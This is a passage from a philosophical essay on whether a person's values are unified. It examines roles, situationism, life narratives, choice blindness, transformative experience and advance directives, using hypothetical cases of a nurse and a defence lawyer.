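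Moral realists, who think some facts are reasons regardless of what anyone cares about, reject the second premise. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) takes an example from the realist T. M. Scanlon, in which a car will hit a pedestrian unless the driver turns the wheel. For a realist, that fact gives any driver a reason to turn the wheel, however she sees herself. Korsgaard replies that things have value only because people value them.

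The third premise seems wrong for identities that nobody adopts for a reason, such as being a daughter. Korsgaard could reply that a daughter who acts as one endorses the identity and can ask herself why. Carlsmith doubts that the daughter has the means to answer that question. He imagines a young man from an atheist household who reads a passage of the Bible and wonders whether to become a Christian. His present identities can't settle this, because he is asking whether they are the right ones to have. The moral law can't settle it either, since it permits both lives.

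Brown challenges the fourth premise with the example of Miguel, a doctor, patriot and Catholic. After a new priest preaches against nationalism and euthanasia, Miguel decides that his faith conflicts with his duties as a doctor and his love of his country, and he loses his faith within six months. He judges one identity by the others and never consults his humanity. He might have done better to consult it, but Korsgaard's argument holds only if he had to.

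Critics have also objected that something can be the source of all value without being valuable itself. Korsgaard now answers that valuing a person simply means treating what the person cares about as worth pursuing. Anyone who pursues her own interests only because they are hers therefore already values herself.

Even so, a person who values her humanity may value something else more. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. Korsgaard holds that the man's obligation to be a good person is deeper than his obligation to the code. Brown replies that an identity isn't the most valuable one just because nobody can escape it.

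If Korsgaard's argument worked, everyone would have one value that underlies all their roles, and a reason to give up roles such as the Mafioso's. Nora still could not work out from it when to go home. Korsgaard accepts that a person's obligations can conflict, and she does not say how to settle these conflicts.

### The lawyer in court and at home

Martin, a hypothetical defence lawyer, interrupts witnesses and challenges every weakness in their stories. At home he is patient and rarely raises his voice. There are at least three explanations for this difference.

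A lawyer may have one value that calls for different conduct in different places. If he cares above all about protecting people who depend on him, he will attack a hostile witness to protect a client and be gentle with his son for the boy's sake. In that case, he would also question a witness gently whenever that served the client better.

He may instead care about different things in each role. In court he wants to win, and he will keep fighting even when a settlement would be better for his client. At home he thinks that desire is childish, and he would be ashamed to feel it over a board game.

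Or he may be performing. Perhaps he thinks the aggression is pointless but knows that paying clients expect it. If so, we would expect him to drop it when no client is present and he has nothing to gain. His gentleness could also be a performance for his wife.

A person can act in front of an audience without performing in this sense. Velleman, in *How We Get Along*, compares people to improvising actors who authentically play themselves by doing what would make sense coming from them as they really are. Martin might exaggerate his manner for the jury and still be sincere.

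### Prompting an identity

Psychologists have tested whether roles affect choices by reminding people of a particular identity before asking them to choose. In *The conflicting choices of alternating selves*, LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk (2010) reminded people of either a role, such as student or family member, or a culture, such as Chinese or American. People's choices shifted towards the prompted identity, but only if they held that identity and identified with it. Wording alone can change people's answers, but it would probably have affected everyone, so this result makes that explanation less likely.

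LeBoeuf and colleagues also found that people were less satisfied with a choice if a different identity was salient when they judged it. A woman who makes a choice while thinking of herself as a student may be disappointed with it when she thinks of herself as a daughter. Like regret, that disappointment doesn't show that she chose wrongly.

In *Social Identity and Preferences* (2010), Benjamin, Choi and Strickland tested whether reminding people of their ethnicity, race or gender changed their patience and willingness to take risks. Asian-American participants made more patient choices when reminded of their ethnicity. So did black participants from non-immigrant families when reminded of their race, although some social scientists had expected that identity to carry a norm of impatience. Reminders of gender had no effect. An earlier draft of the paper had reported that the reminder of race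 made non-immigrant black participants more averse to risk, and that reminders of gender did change choices. The result for Asian-Americans deserves the most confidence because it is the only one that is the same in both versions.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal (2014) tested the honesty of 128 employees of a large international bank. Each employee tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, with up to 20 dollars at stake on each toss. Beforehand, some answered questions about their work at the bank and others about everyday matters such as watching television. Those reminded of their work reported winning 58.2 per cent of tosses, compared with 51.6 per cent for the rest. If each group actually won half its tosses, the first falsely reported roughly 16 per cent of its losing tosses as wins, and the second roughly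 3 per cent.

Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo (2019) used the same task with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant increase in dishonesty. The results may differ because banks teach their staff different standards of acceptable behavior, or because the first result was partly luck. Even if the first result is sound, it doesn't show that bankers value honesty less at work. Like Lecky's poor spellers, some may have done what they think bankers do, without approving of dishonesty any more than usual.

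### Situations and character

If a few questions about work can change how honest people are, people may have no settled character. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed studies of behavior and found that people's conduct in one situation seldom correlated above about .30 with their conduct in another. In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris defended *situationism*, the view that most people are honest or compassionate only in particular kinds of situation, if at all.

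Its defenders often cite a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, in which seminary students walked past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Sixty-three per cent of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those in the greatest hurry. But the hurried students knew someone was waiting for them. They may have cared about the man but given too much weight to being punctual, which would show poor judgment more than a lack of compassion.

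A correlation of .30 between single occasions is also compatible with large and lasting differences between people. If a person's conduct on any two occasions correlates at r, the correlation between averages of n occasions each is

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If behaviour on one occasion correlates at .30 with behaviour on another, averages over two sets of 20 occasions correlate at about .90. William Fleeson reported a similar pattern in 2001 among people who recorded their behaviour several times a day. Each person's behaviour varied a great deal from hour to hour, but their average was highly stable. He concluded that a trait is a distribution of behaviour, with some people's distributions centred higher than others'.

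However, averaging Martin's combative and gentle behavior would describe him as mildly assertive, which he isn't in any setting. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed in 1995 that the variation itself is part of a person's character and takes the form of *if-then signatures*. Observers at a children's summer camp had found that two children could be equally aggressive overall, even though one lashed out when adults warned him and the other when children approached him in a friendly way. These patterns tended to recur over the summer.

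Both replies defend the stability of behaviour, but neither shows that a person's values are unified. Martin could be fierce in court and gentle at home for thirty years whether he has one underlying value or two that he has never reconciled.

### What someone like me does here

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his colleagues describe a simpler mechanism in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They suggest that people often decide how to act by asking, usually without putting it into words, what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. They think the brain answers by completing a familiar pattern, much as a language model continues a text. People learn these patterns from what others do, approve of and punish, so the account doesn't need to assume that they choose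 by a fixed ranking of outcomes.

On a strong reading, this view leaves little room for personal values. It implies that Nora stays late because the other nurses on her ward do, and that if she moved to a ward where everyone left at six, she would soon do the same without feeling uneasy. But if she kept staying late after the move, or left at six and felt uneasy about it for months, a concern for patients that she had brought with her would explain her conduct better than custom would.

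A person's values can also be part of her answer to the question "what kind of person am I?" Nora may think of herself as a nurse who always finishes handing over a patient before she leaves. Pattern completion would then explain how this value moves her to act, and the value would still be part of the explanation.

Dissent is a harder case for Leibo and colleagues' account. Suppose a nurse reports a dangerous shortcut that everyone she works with takes. Leibo and colleagues could say that she did what a conscientious nurse does. But if a description of the person can be chosen afterwards to fit any act, the account doesn't rule anything out. To predict that she would report the shortcut, the account would have to include beforehand how much she cares about safety, which looks very much like one of her values. The account does explain well how someone can spend years doing what people like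 her do without asking whether it is worth doing. On Watson's definition, such conduct would not by itself show that she values what she does.

### A rule for each role

Martin might say that he has one outlook after all, because he follows a rule: in court, give more weight to winning, and at home, give more weight to kindness. Such a rule has the form "in role R, weigh V". As a formula, it gives each option a score:

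Score in role R = Σ wᵥ(R) × (how well the option serves value V)

Here wᵥ(R) is the weight that value V has in role R. Suppose that pressing someone about their drinking scores 10 for winning and 0 for kindness, and letting the subject drop scores 2 and 8. In court, where winning has a weight of 0.7 and kindness 0.3, pressing totals 7 and letting it drop totals 3.8, so Martin presses the witness. At home, where the weights are swapped, pressing totals 3 and letting it drop totals 6.2, so he lets the subject drop with his son.

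Anyone's conduct fits a rule that weights values by role if the weights can differ between roles without limit. Even a man who preaches honesty at church and cheats his customers follows such a rule. If having one were enough to unify a person's values, no one could be divided between roles.

Korsgaard thinks that acting on general principles makes someone a single agent and not, as Carlsmith quotes her, "a mere heap, of unrelated impulses". Martin's rule is general, since it covers every case he argues. But two general principles can still conflict when both apply at once. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard also says that a person's reasons for regarding herself as one agent are practical. Nora has such a reason at six o'clock, because she cannot be in two places. The rule "On the ward, patients first" would keep her on the ward, but she rejects it every evening in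 her kitchen, so for her it only describes the split between ward and home.

Velleman gives a reason to want more than this. He imagines a man who seeks both great wealth and a simple life of reflection, and who weighs his reasons skilfully each time he has to choose. Velleman still calls him irrational, because he holds on to goals that he can't achieve together and could change them. Nora's goals aren't so far apart. Her rule of going home at six except in emergencies would unite her two roles on this question, provided she accepted it both on the ward and at home, and for reasons she could give in either place. (A life story might connect her roles in another way.)

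Martin's rule could meet the same standard. He may believe that a fair trial needs someone to attack the prosecution's case, and that a child needs a father who doesn't attack him. He can hold both beliefs in court and at home, and they explain why the weights change when he enters the courtroom. Suppose police charge his son with theft, and the boy asks Martin to test his story before the trial. The rule belongs to a single outlook if Martin can work out from those beliefs how hard to press him, but not if he can only wait to see whether he feels more like a lawyer or a father that evening.

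## Narrative: whether a life story makes a person's values one

Martin's beliefs about trials and children explain why he behaves differently in two places on the same day. Nora's living will and her remark last Sunday are twelve years apart. No rule about roles connects them, but many philosophers and psychologists think a life story could.

### Three claims about life stories

The descriptive claim is that people understand their lives as stories. The ethical claim is that they ought to, because a good life requires it. The constitutive claim is that telling the story makes a person's values their own. These claims are easy to confuse, and a philosopher who holds one often holds another.

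Daniel Dennett makes the descriptive claim. In *Against Narrativity*, Galen Strawson quotes him as saying that people are all "virtuoso novelists" who try to make everything they do cohere into one good story. Dennett thinks the self is that story's main fictional character. Charles Taylor makes the same claim because he thinks people can't help asking where they stand in relation to what they find good, and can answer only by seeing their lives as a story with a direction.

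Alasdair MacIntyre and Paul Ricoeur are more concerned with the ethical claim. MacIntyre held that a good life has the unity of a quest for the good life itself. Ricoeur doubted that anyone could give their life as a whole an ethical character without gathering it into a narrative.

Marya Schechtman makes the constitutive claim that a person creates his identity by forming an autobiographical narrative. In her view, the parts of the narrative he can't put into words are his only to a lesser degree. Velleman also defends a version of this claim. He agrees with Dennett that people make up the character they call themselves, but denies that the character is fictional. Someone who tells himself that he is going for a walk may get up partly because he has said so, and his telling the story then helps make it true.

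### One life, two stories

A person who tells her life as a story gives some episodes more weight than others, explains her changes of mind, and ends up with a sense of what it would be in character for her to do next. According to Habermas and Reese (2015), in *Getting a life takes time*, these explanations matter most when a person's traits or roles change, because a fixed self-description no longer gives her a sense of being the same person. Köber and Habermas (2017), in *How stable is the personal past*, give the example of an insecure student who comes home from a semester abroad with more confidence. If she can explain how the semester changed her, she can keep both the trip and her earlier insecurity in her story; otherwise she may drop both so that her past fits her present.

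Nora could connect her living will to last Sunday's remark in at least two ways. In one telling, her view of what her children need has changed, but her values have not. She has always lived for the people who depend on her, which is also why she stays late for her patients. She refused the ventilator at 39 because her children were small and she didn't want them to grow up around a sickbed. Now that they are teenagers, she thinks they would rather have her alive in any condition, so she would accept the ventilator.

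In the other telling, Nora has always prized her independence. She refused the ventilator because she couldn't bear the thought of other people washing and feeding her, and she stays late because the ward is where she feels most capable. But over twelve years she watched patients live well with daily care, and she gradually stopped seeing dependence as humiliating. On this account her values did change, and the story explains why.

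Both stories fit everything Nora has done so far, but they imply different choices later. Suppose she has a severe stroke at 62, when both children have left home and would have to give up their jobs to look after her. She would probably refuse the ventilator if she lives for her dependants, but might well agree to it if she has come to accept dependence. A letter she wrote at 39 about her reasons could show which story is right. If she left no such record and remembers both motives, her past may not favour either story.

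### Strawson's reply

Battersby (2006) notes in *Narrativity, Self, and Self-Representation* that the narrative view had become virtually the standard one by the time Strawson wrote. Strawson rejects both the descriptive and the ethical claim. He first distinguishes the human being from the self, the inner presence a person takes herself to be. Henry James, for example, knew that he had written a certain early book but felt it was the work of "quite another person".

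*Diachronic* people experience themselves as selves that existed in the more distant past and will exist in the more distant future. *Episodic* people don't, though they know they are the same human beings throughout. Strawson, who counts himself as episodic, remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush up toward him, but he has no sense that it happened to the self he is now. He thinks the difference between the two types is probably innate and has nothing to do with poor memory.

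Strawson thinks a diachronic person sees her life as a story only if she also looks for some large pattern in it, which he calls *form-finding*, and arguably fits it to a familiar kind of story, which he calls *story-telling*. Many storytellers also engage in *revision*, falsifying the past without realizing it. Story-telling is a kind of form-finding, but otherwise a person can have any of these tendencies without the others. Strawson believes that he has none of them, and that people who make the descriptive claim are generalizing from their own case.

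Against the ethical claim, Strawson points to Montaigne, who had a terrible memory and a great gift for friendship. Musicians improve through practice without remembering the sessions, and Strawson thinks people can develop morally in the same way. He also thinks that telling one's story usually does harm. People alter a memory slightly each time they recall it, so those who talk about themselves most may end up furthest from the truth about themselves.

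The most relevant example in Galen Strawson's "Against Narrativity" is the Earl of Shaftesbury, who didn't mind becoming "twenty successive selfs" as long as he kept his "opinion", meaning his outlook and moral character. Someone like that could have stable and coherent values without a life story that unifies them.

Lukić (2024) treats episodic people as a very small number of exceptions to the narrative view and concludes that Strawson has limited that view without offering a valid alternative. Hyvärinen, in *'Against Narrativity' Reconsidered*, recognizes himself in the description of an episodic person and agrees that others have overstated the role of narrative. Nobody seems to know how common episodic people are. Strawson's own evidence is mostly introspection and the writings of authors he admires, and he admits that a person who revises his past would not be aware of doing so.

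Schechtman later weakened her view. She now holds that to be a person, someone has to recognize that their past has consequences for them, such as debts and promises, but they don't have to feel that it happened to their present self. Strawson could accept this, since he grants that his past has a special moral relevance for him. But recognizing debts and promises doesn't rank episodes or explain changes of mind, so the weaker view no longer implies that a story unifies a person's values.

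A defender of MacIntyre might say instead that a life can have the unity of a story even if the person living it never tells one. Strawson answers that a good biographer can find a story in any human life, however disordered, and even in a horse's. A coherent story can also be about a person who remains divided. Sartre's student, turning back at the Spanish border and setting out again a month later, could be the subject of an excellent novel without being any less divided.

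### Telling it again years later

If a story holds a person's values together over time, the story should last too. Köber and Habermas asked 164 Germans to write down their seven most important memories and then talk for about fifteen minutes about how they had become who they were. Participants did this again at intervals of up to eight years, and the researchers measured how much of each account they repeated.

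People who told their life story at 16 and again at 20 repeated about a third of it. Two older groups, aged around 44 and 69 when they retold theirs after the same four-year gap, repeated 60 and 63 per cent. The lists of important memories changed more, with only 36 and 45 per cent of memories reappearing in the older groups. Events that most people expect at a certain age, such as starting school or getting married, were more likely than others to reappear.

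Some of this turnover comes from retelling a long story, not from the passing years. Twenty-year-olds who retold their lives after only two weeks repeated just 60 per cent. Köber and Habermas didn't ask the older groups to repeat the task so soon. If the older groups would have repeated about as much as the twenty-year-olds did, their stories changed barely more in four years than they would have in two weeks.

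Forgetting only partly explains what people leave out of their life stories. In *Explaining change in content of life narratives over time* (Camia and Habermas, 2020), people could remember omitted events when prompted, and what they included seemed to depend on how relevant an event was to them when they spoke. A changed story may therefore mean that the person's concerns have changed.

However, the counts give little direct evidence about values, because they record which events a person mentions and not how she interprets them. Nora could tell the story of her devotion this year and the story of her independence in four years, mention the same events both times, and score 100 per cent. By contrast, Köber and Habermas report that when students in an earlier study wrote about ten key events, only 17 per cent of the events were the same after three years, but the emotional tone of the accounts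 was moderately stable and their themes somewhat less so. The results also can't settle whether Strawson is right about episodic people, because the researchers asked everyone for a life story, and someone who never thinks of his life as a story can still tell one when asked.

### Defending a choice one never made

Köber and Habermas could not check whether the explanations in people's stories were true, but Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to check people's explanations of much smaller decisions. In their first experiment, published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87 per cent of the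 swaps went unnoticed at the time. Some people explained their choice by mentioning features that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call such sincere but false explanations *confabulation*, and they call the failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions because few people care much about photographs of strangers. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate their agreement with twelve statements. A hidden strip of paper then reversed the wording of two of the statements, so that someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email appeared to have wanted to permit it. When participants read their answers aloud and discussed them, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own, and many argued for it coherently. Even when their original answers were at the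 ends of the scale, participants left almost a third of the reversals uncorrected.

Trust explains part of this, since people seldom have reason to suspect that a form they filled in minutes ago has changed. Many of those who did spot a reversal assumed that they had misread the question. But people with firm reasons for their first answer should have had trouble arguing for the opposite one. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of manipulated responses in the choice blindness paradigm*, found that people were more likely to correct a swap if their opinion was extreme, but that how central it was to them made no difference.

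Some people keep the false opinion. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 people answered questions about Swedish politics on a tablet, which moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. They accepted about half of these changes. A week later, 41 per cent of the accepted answers were still on the new side, whereas people had switched sides on 12 per cent of the unaltered answers.

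That comparison exaggerates the effect, because people were more likely to accept a change to an opinion they held with little confidence, and such opinions may drift anyway. A fairer comparison includes the changes that people corrected. In that comparison, changed answers moved about 13 points further than unchanged ones on a 100-point scale after a few minutes, and about 5 points further after a week. An earlier study with faces found no lasting effect, according to the same paper.

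Strandberg and Sivén's team also asked half the participants to explain their answers. Among people who accepted a change, those who gave reasons moved about 10 points further towards the false opinion. But the group that gave reasons had corrected slightly more of the changes, so the changes they accepted may have involved opinions they held more weakly. Across all changed answers, the two groups didn't differ significantly. The researchers report the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people, but it is still uncertain how much of the shift came from giving reasons.

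These experiments concern single answers, and nobody has swapped an entire life story. But they do show that an explanation's fluency is weak evidence of its truth. If a clerk had mistakenly recorded that Nora, at 39, wanted the ventilator, she might read the form today and sincerely explain that she was thinking of her small children.

### The cold water and the order of a life

People can also misjudge an episode they remember accurately in other respects. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues published in 1993, 32 men held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. When the researchers let them choose which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one.

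Kahneman's explanation was that people judge a remembered episode mainly by its worst moment and its last, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute and then falls evenly to 5:

Total pain, short trial: 60 × 8 = 480

Total pain, long trial: 480 + 30 × 6.5 = 675

Average of worst and last moments, short trial: (8 + 8)/2 = 8

Average of worst and last moments, long trial: (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5

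He later described this as a conflict between an *experiencing self*, which lives through every second, and a *remembering self*, which keeps the story and makes the decisions. A person who always followed the remembering self would choose more pain to have a better memory of it.

Velleman nevertheless argued in 1991 that the order of events can matter to how good a life is. He compared two lives that both contain ten unhappy years of marriage followed by years of contentment. In one, the couple divorces, and the person finds happiness with someone else but regards the first marriage as a dead loss. In the other, the couple works through its troubles, which become the foundation of a happy marriage. Many people think the second life is better, even if both contain the same good and bad moments. Velleman argued that this is because later events can change what earlier ones meant, so the worth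 of a life is not simply the sum of its moments.

His argument doesn't justify the men's choice of the longer trial, because the last thirty seconds didn't make the first minute worthwhile or teach them anything. Most would presumably have changed their minds if someone had told them that the long trial was the short one with extra pain added. People who prefer the repaired marriage do so even though they know that the moments are equally pleasant. So a preference for a good ending can be either a mistake about how much a person suffered or a value the person really holds.

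Not everyone holds it. Strawson says that he is completely uninterested in what he has made of his life, so the order of its events may matter very little to him. (Whether the earlier shape of a life should guide the care of someone with dementia is a related question.)

### Discovered, created or invented

A person who tells her life story *discovers* unity if her values already fitted together as the story describes. She *creates* unity if telling the story leads her to live by it, and *invents* unity if only the story is coherent. With the same story, she may create unity in her future and invent it in her past. If Nora adopts the story of her devotion and writes a new living will to match, she may make it true that her dependants come first from now on. But adopting the story can't change why she refused the ventilator at 39. If she had no clear reason then, she invents one by saying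 she did it for her children's sake.

Velleman's example of the walk supports creation, but only for what people go on to do. Creation also requires more than telling the story. If Nora talks about her devotion at every family lunch but takes on extra shifts she doesn't need on the children's birthdays, her story is an invention and isn't making her devoted. A story compatible with anything she did would unify her values no better than Martin's rule would unify his if he could change its weights at will.

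The constitutive claim therefore seems too strong. People like Shaftesbury could have unified values without a story, and the people in the park could give a coherent account of opinions they had never held. A story probably helps most in cases like Nora's, where a person's past supports more than one account of what she cares about and she still has time to act on one. Her doctors could describe the stroke to her now, including what her children would have to do, and write down her answer and her reasons. They shouldn't try to work out which story is true and deduce from it what she would want at 62.

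## Transformative experience: choosing for a future self with other values

Nora's doctors can describe a severe stroke to her, including what it would demand of her children. But she may not learn from a description what it is like to depend on others all day, and living that way might change what she cares about. She faced this kind of choice at 33, when she had to decide whether to have her first child.

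### Paul's argument

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person something she could not have known without it and also changes what she cares about. Tasting a strange fruit usually does only the first. Having a child, Paul's main example, often does both. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that people cannot rationally make this choice in the way that seems most natural, by imagining what parenthood would be like for them. For Nora at 33, the argument runs:

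1. Before she has a child, Nora cannot know what having one would be like for her.
2. If she cannot know what it would be like, she cannot judge how good it would be for her.
3. If she cannot judge how good it would be, she cannot rationally choose by comparing it with life without a child.
4. So she cannot rationally choose in that way.

The third step relies on decision theory, in which a rational person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Without a value for parenthood, Nora can't calculate the total for having a child. The argument applies equally to a decision to stay childless because parenthood looks dreary. It doesn't apply to a woman who avoids pregnancy because it would endanger her life, since her choice doesn't depend on what motherhood is like.

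The change in what a person cares about creates a second difficulty. Even if Nora could foresee her life as a mother in detail, she would have to decide whether to judge it by her values at 33 or by the ones she would have afterwards. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines someone whom Dracula has invited to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted are delighted with their new lives and recommend the change. But the bite may have changed what they want, so their delight is doubtful evidence for someone who is still human.

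### Testimony and statistics

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reject the second premise. They imagine a fairground closet that gives visitors an experience unlike any other. Thousands have tried it, and all of them greatly valued it. A newcomer can't know what the experience is like, but she has excellent evidence that it is good. Similarly, people who have never suffered torture know enough to avoid it. If half of those who try durian like it and half find it slightly nauseating, a newcomer can assign each outcome a probability of one half and decide how much risk to take.

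They add that Paul's argument would apply to almost every decision. Someone who accepts a first date has some chance of ending up a parent, and would have to put a value on that outcome too.

Other critics reject the first premise. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent. Paul replies that parenthood may then not be transformative for that person. Amy Kind thinks imagining parenthood is harder than imagining babysitting, but that the difference is only one of degree. Harman's and Kind's arguments work less well for someone born deaf who is considering an operation that would let her hear.

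Statistics can also mislead a person who doesn't know which group she belongs to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives an example from Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one doesn't know that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is a half. Similarly, perhaps nobody knows which traits affect whether a person will be glad to have become a parent.

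Paul's main reply is that a choice this personal should rest on values the chooser has assigned herself, not on other people's ratings. That seems too strict, since people sensibly take advice about careers and operations. The vampire example provides a better reply. Visitors to the closet presumably judge it by the values they had when they went in, whereas parents judge parenthood by values that parenthood helped to give them. Nora can learn from testimony how likely she is to be glad afterwards, but not how much that gladness should count now.

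In her 2014 book, Paul proposes that people choose transformative experiences for the sake of discovery. Nora would then decide whether to have a child by asking whether she wants to find out what motherhood is like and who she would become. She would not need to predict whether she would enjoy it. But losing a leg would also be revealing, and curiosity alone is a poor reason to lose one, so people must already have some idea of which discoveries are worth making. Paul's proposal also leaves out the child, whose prospects should matter to the decision whatever Nora learns about herself.

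### Averaging over selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew keeps decision theory and has a person consider how each of her past, present and future selves rates the options. Each rating gets a weight, and she chooses the option with the highest weighted average. If she doesn't know what her future self will be like, she can also weight the possible future selves by how likely each is.

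Suppose that at 33 Nora rates a life with a child at 2 out of 10 and a life without one at 8. She expects to rate them 9 and 3 at 43, whichever she chooses. Leaving out her past selves, her present self might get a weight of 0.6 and her future self 0.4:

With a child: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8

Without a child: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0

She should stay childless. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, she should have the child:

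With a child: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.9

Without a child: 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5

Equal weights give a tie at 5.5, so the advice depends on which self gets more weight. Nora at 33 could get the advice she prefers by giving herself nearly all the weight, and Nora at 43 would have the same reason to give nearly all of it to herself. Averaging their preferred weights would also require deciding how to weight that average.

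The example also assumes that her later ratings don't depend on her choice. If she would later give a 9 to whichever life she chose, the two later ratings would cancel out, and the childless life would score higher as long as her present ratings had any weight.

Another problem is that a 9 at 43 may not mean the same as a 9 at 33. The numbers represent how strongly each self prefers one life to another, and one self's numbers would represent its preferences equally well if they were all doubled. If Nora's later ratings are doubled to 18 and 6, the first set of weights gives 8.4 with a child and 7.2 without, and the advice reverses. Pettigrew proposes finding a difference between two outcomes that both selves care about equally, and scaling their ratings so that this difference is the same size for both. If motherhood changed how much Nora cared about nearly everything, she might not find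 one.

Paul objects that averaging treats a person's future self like another member of a committee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rachael Briggs instead gives authority to all the preferences a person actually comes to have, without favouring present ones. If Nora never becomes a mother, that would exclude the wishes she would have had as one. But her actual preferences at 33 and 43 could still conflict.

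### Big decisions and aspiration

Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in a 2006 paper that decisions fall outside ordinary rational choice when they change a person's core beliefs and desires and are hard to undo. She described a man who put off having children because all his friends had become boring after having them. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. The outcome was as bad as he had feared by his old standards but good by the ones he had acquired. Ullmann-Margalit thought people often avoid facing such decisions by drifting into them through small steps.

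Agnes Callard thinks the small steps can be rational. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes a student who takes a music appreciation class although she can't yet hear what is good about the music. If the student cared only about her grade, she would have no reason to keep listening once she had secured it. She listens because she wants to hear what her teacher hears, and she knows her present idea of it is poor. Callard says such a person acts on a *proleptic* reason, one based both on something she already cares about, such as pleasing the teacher, and on a value she hopes to acquire but so far grasps only in part.

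If Nora at 33 had spent weekends looking after her sister's baby, hoping to understand why her sister found it so absorbing, she would have been learning to value motherhood before committing to it, and could have stopped. Callard's account of aspiration fits that process better than a single calculation does. It is less useful for explaining how an unplanned pregnancy or a stroke can change people who never aspired to such a change. People can also aspire to bad values. For example, a teenager who admires a gang may try to become as hard as its members.

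### The Russian nobleman and Margo

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined someone who tries to stop his future self from acting on new values. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates, and he means to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it.

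Usually the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. If the older man is still the person to whom his wife made the promise, he can release her, but if that person no longer exists, nobody can. It is hard to believe that a change of politics ends a life, because the older man still owes the younger man's debts. Rebecca Chan suggests that someone can remain the same person but lose the practical identity that his self-interest depended on. That would explain why the young man saw no benefit to himself in the older man's comfort, but it would not settle who can release the wife.

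The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the case of a real woman, Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease, to raise a similar problem. A medical student who visited her described her as one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed reading mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to change at random, and she painted much the same picture over and over. Dworkin asked readers to suppose that, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now had pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

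Dworkin would withhold them. Graham (2020), in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, explains that Dworkin distinguished *experiential interests* (in things people enjoy) from *critical interests* (in what they judge important to a good life). He held that Margo can still enjoy herself but can no longer judge what would make her life as a whole go well. Her earlier judgment therefore stands, because she has made no later one with the same authority. Dworkin called this *precedent autonomy*.

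Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that Margo's doctors owe their care to Margo as she is now. When Margo signed her directive, she had never lived with dementia and may have expected misery. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape. In *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, Dresser (2004) considers patients who left no clear instructions and suggests that a family should not be free to refuse oral antibiotics for someone with mild dementia who still enjoys many activities and relationships.

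In 1999, Agnieszka Jaworska challenged Dworkin's account of the patients themselves. She argued that a person can value something without being able to survey her life as a whole. She values it if she thinks she would be wrong to stop caring about it, or if her self-worth depends on it. One of Jaworska's examples is a man with Alzheimer's who took pride in helping a psychologist with his research and looked down on the games at his day centre. If Margo thinks of her painting in that way, she has present values that could compete with her directive. If she merely enjoys it, Jaworska's argument does not apply to her, though Dresser's still might.

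The case for following the directive is strongest if the earlier Margo understood that she might be happy and refused treatment anyway. Someone may think it matters more to be remembered as a scholar than to have ten contented years she cannot follow. But if she signed because she expected to be constantly afraid, her directive was based on a mistake about what would happen to her, and even someone who accepts precedent autonomy has reason to doubt that it applies.

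Graham argues that some patients with brain injuries can form new critical interests, even though they cannot speak or move. As many as 15 per cent of patients carefully diagnosed as awake but unaware are in fact conscious. One such man used brain activity to answer yes-or-no questions, and indicated that he enjoyed watching hockey and was not in pain.

Evidence also suggests that people adjust to severe disability. In one study, 36 per cent of healthy people said they would want treatment withdrawn if they had locked-in syndrome, in which a person stays fully aware but can usually move only the eyes. In another, 72 per cent of people with the condition said they were happy, though happier patients may have been more willing to take part. Of those surveyed, 58 per cent would not have wanted doctors to restart their hearts. Graham concludes that families should rely less on what patients used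 to value and more on what their days are probably like now. But knowing that a patient's values may have changed is not enough to know how they changed.

Nora's conflict with her living will is easier to resolve than Margo's while she can still think it through. She can rewrite it.

### Expecting to stay the same

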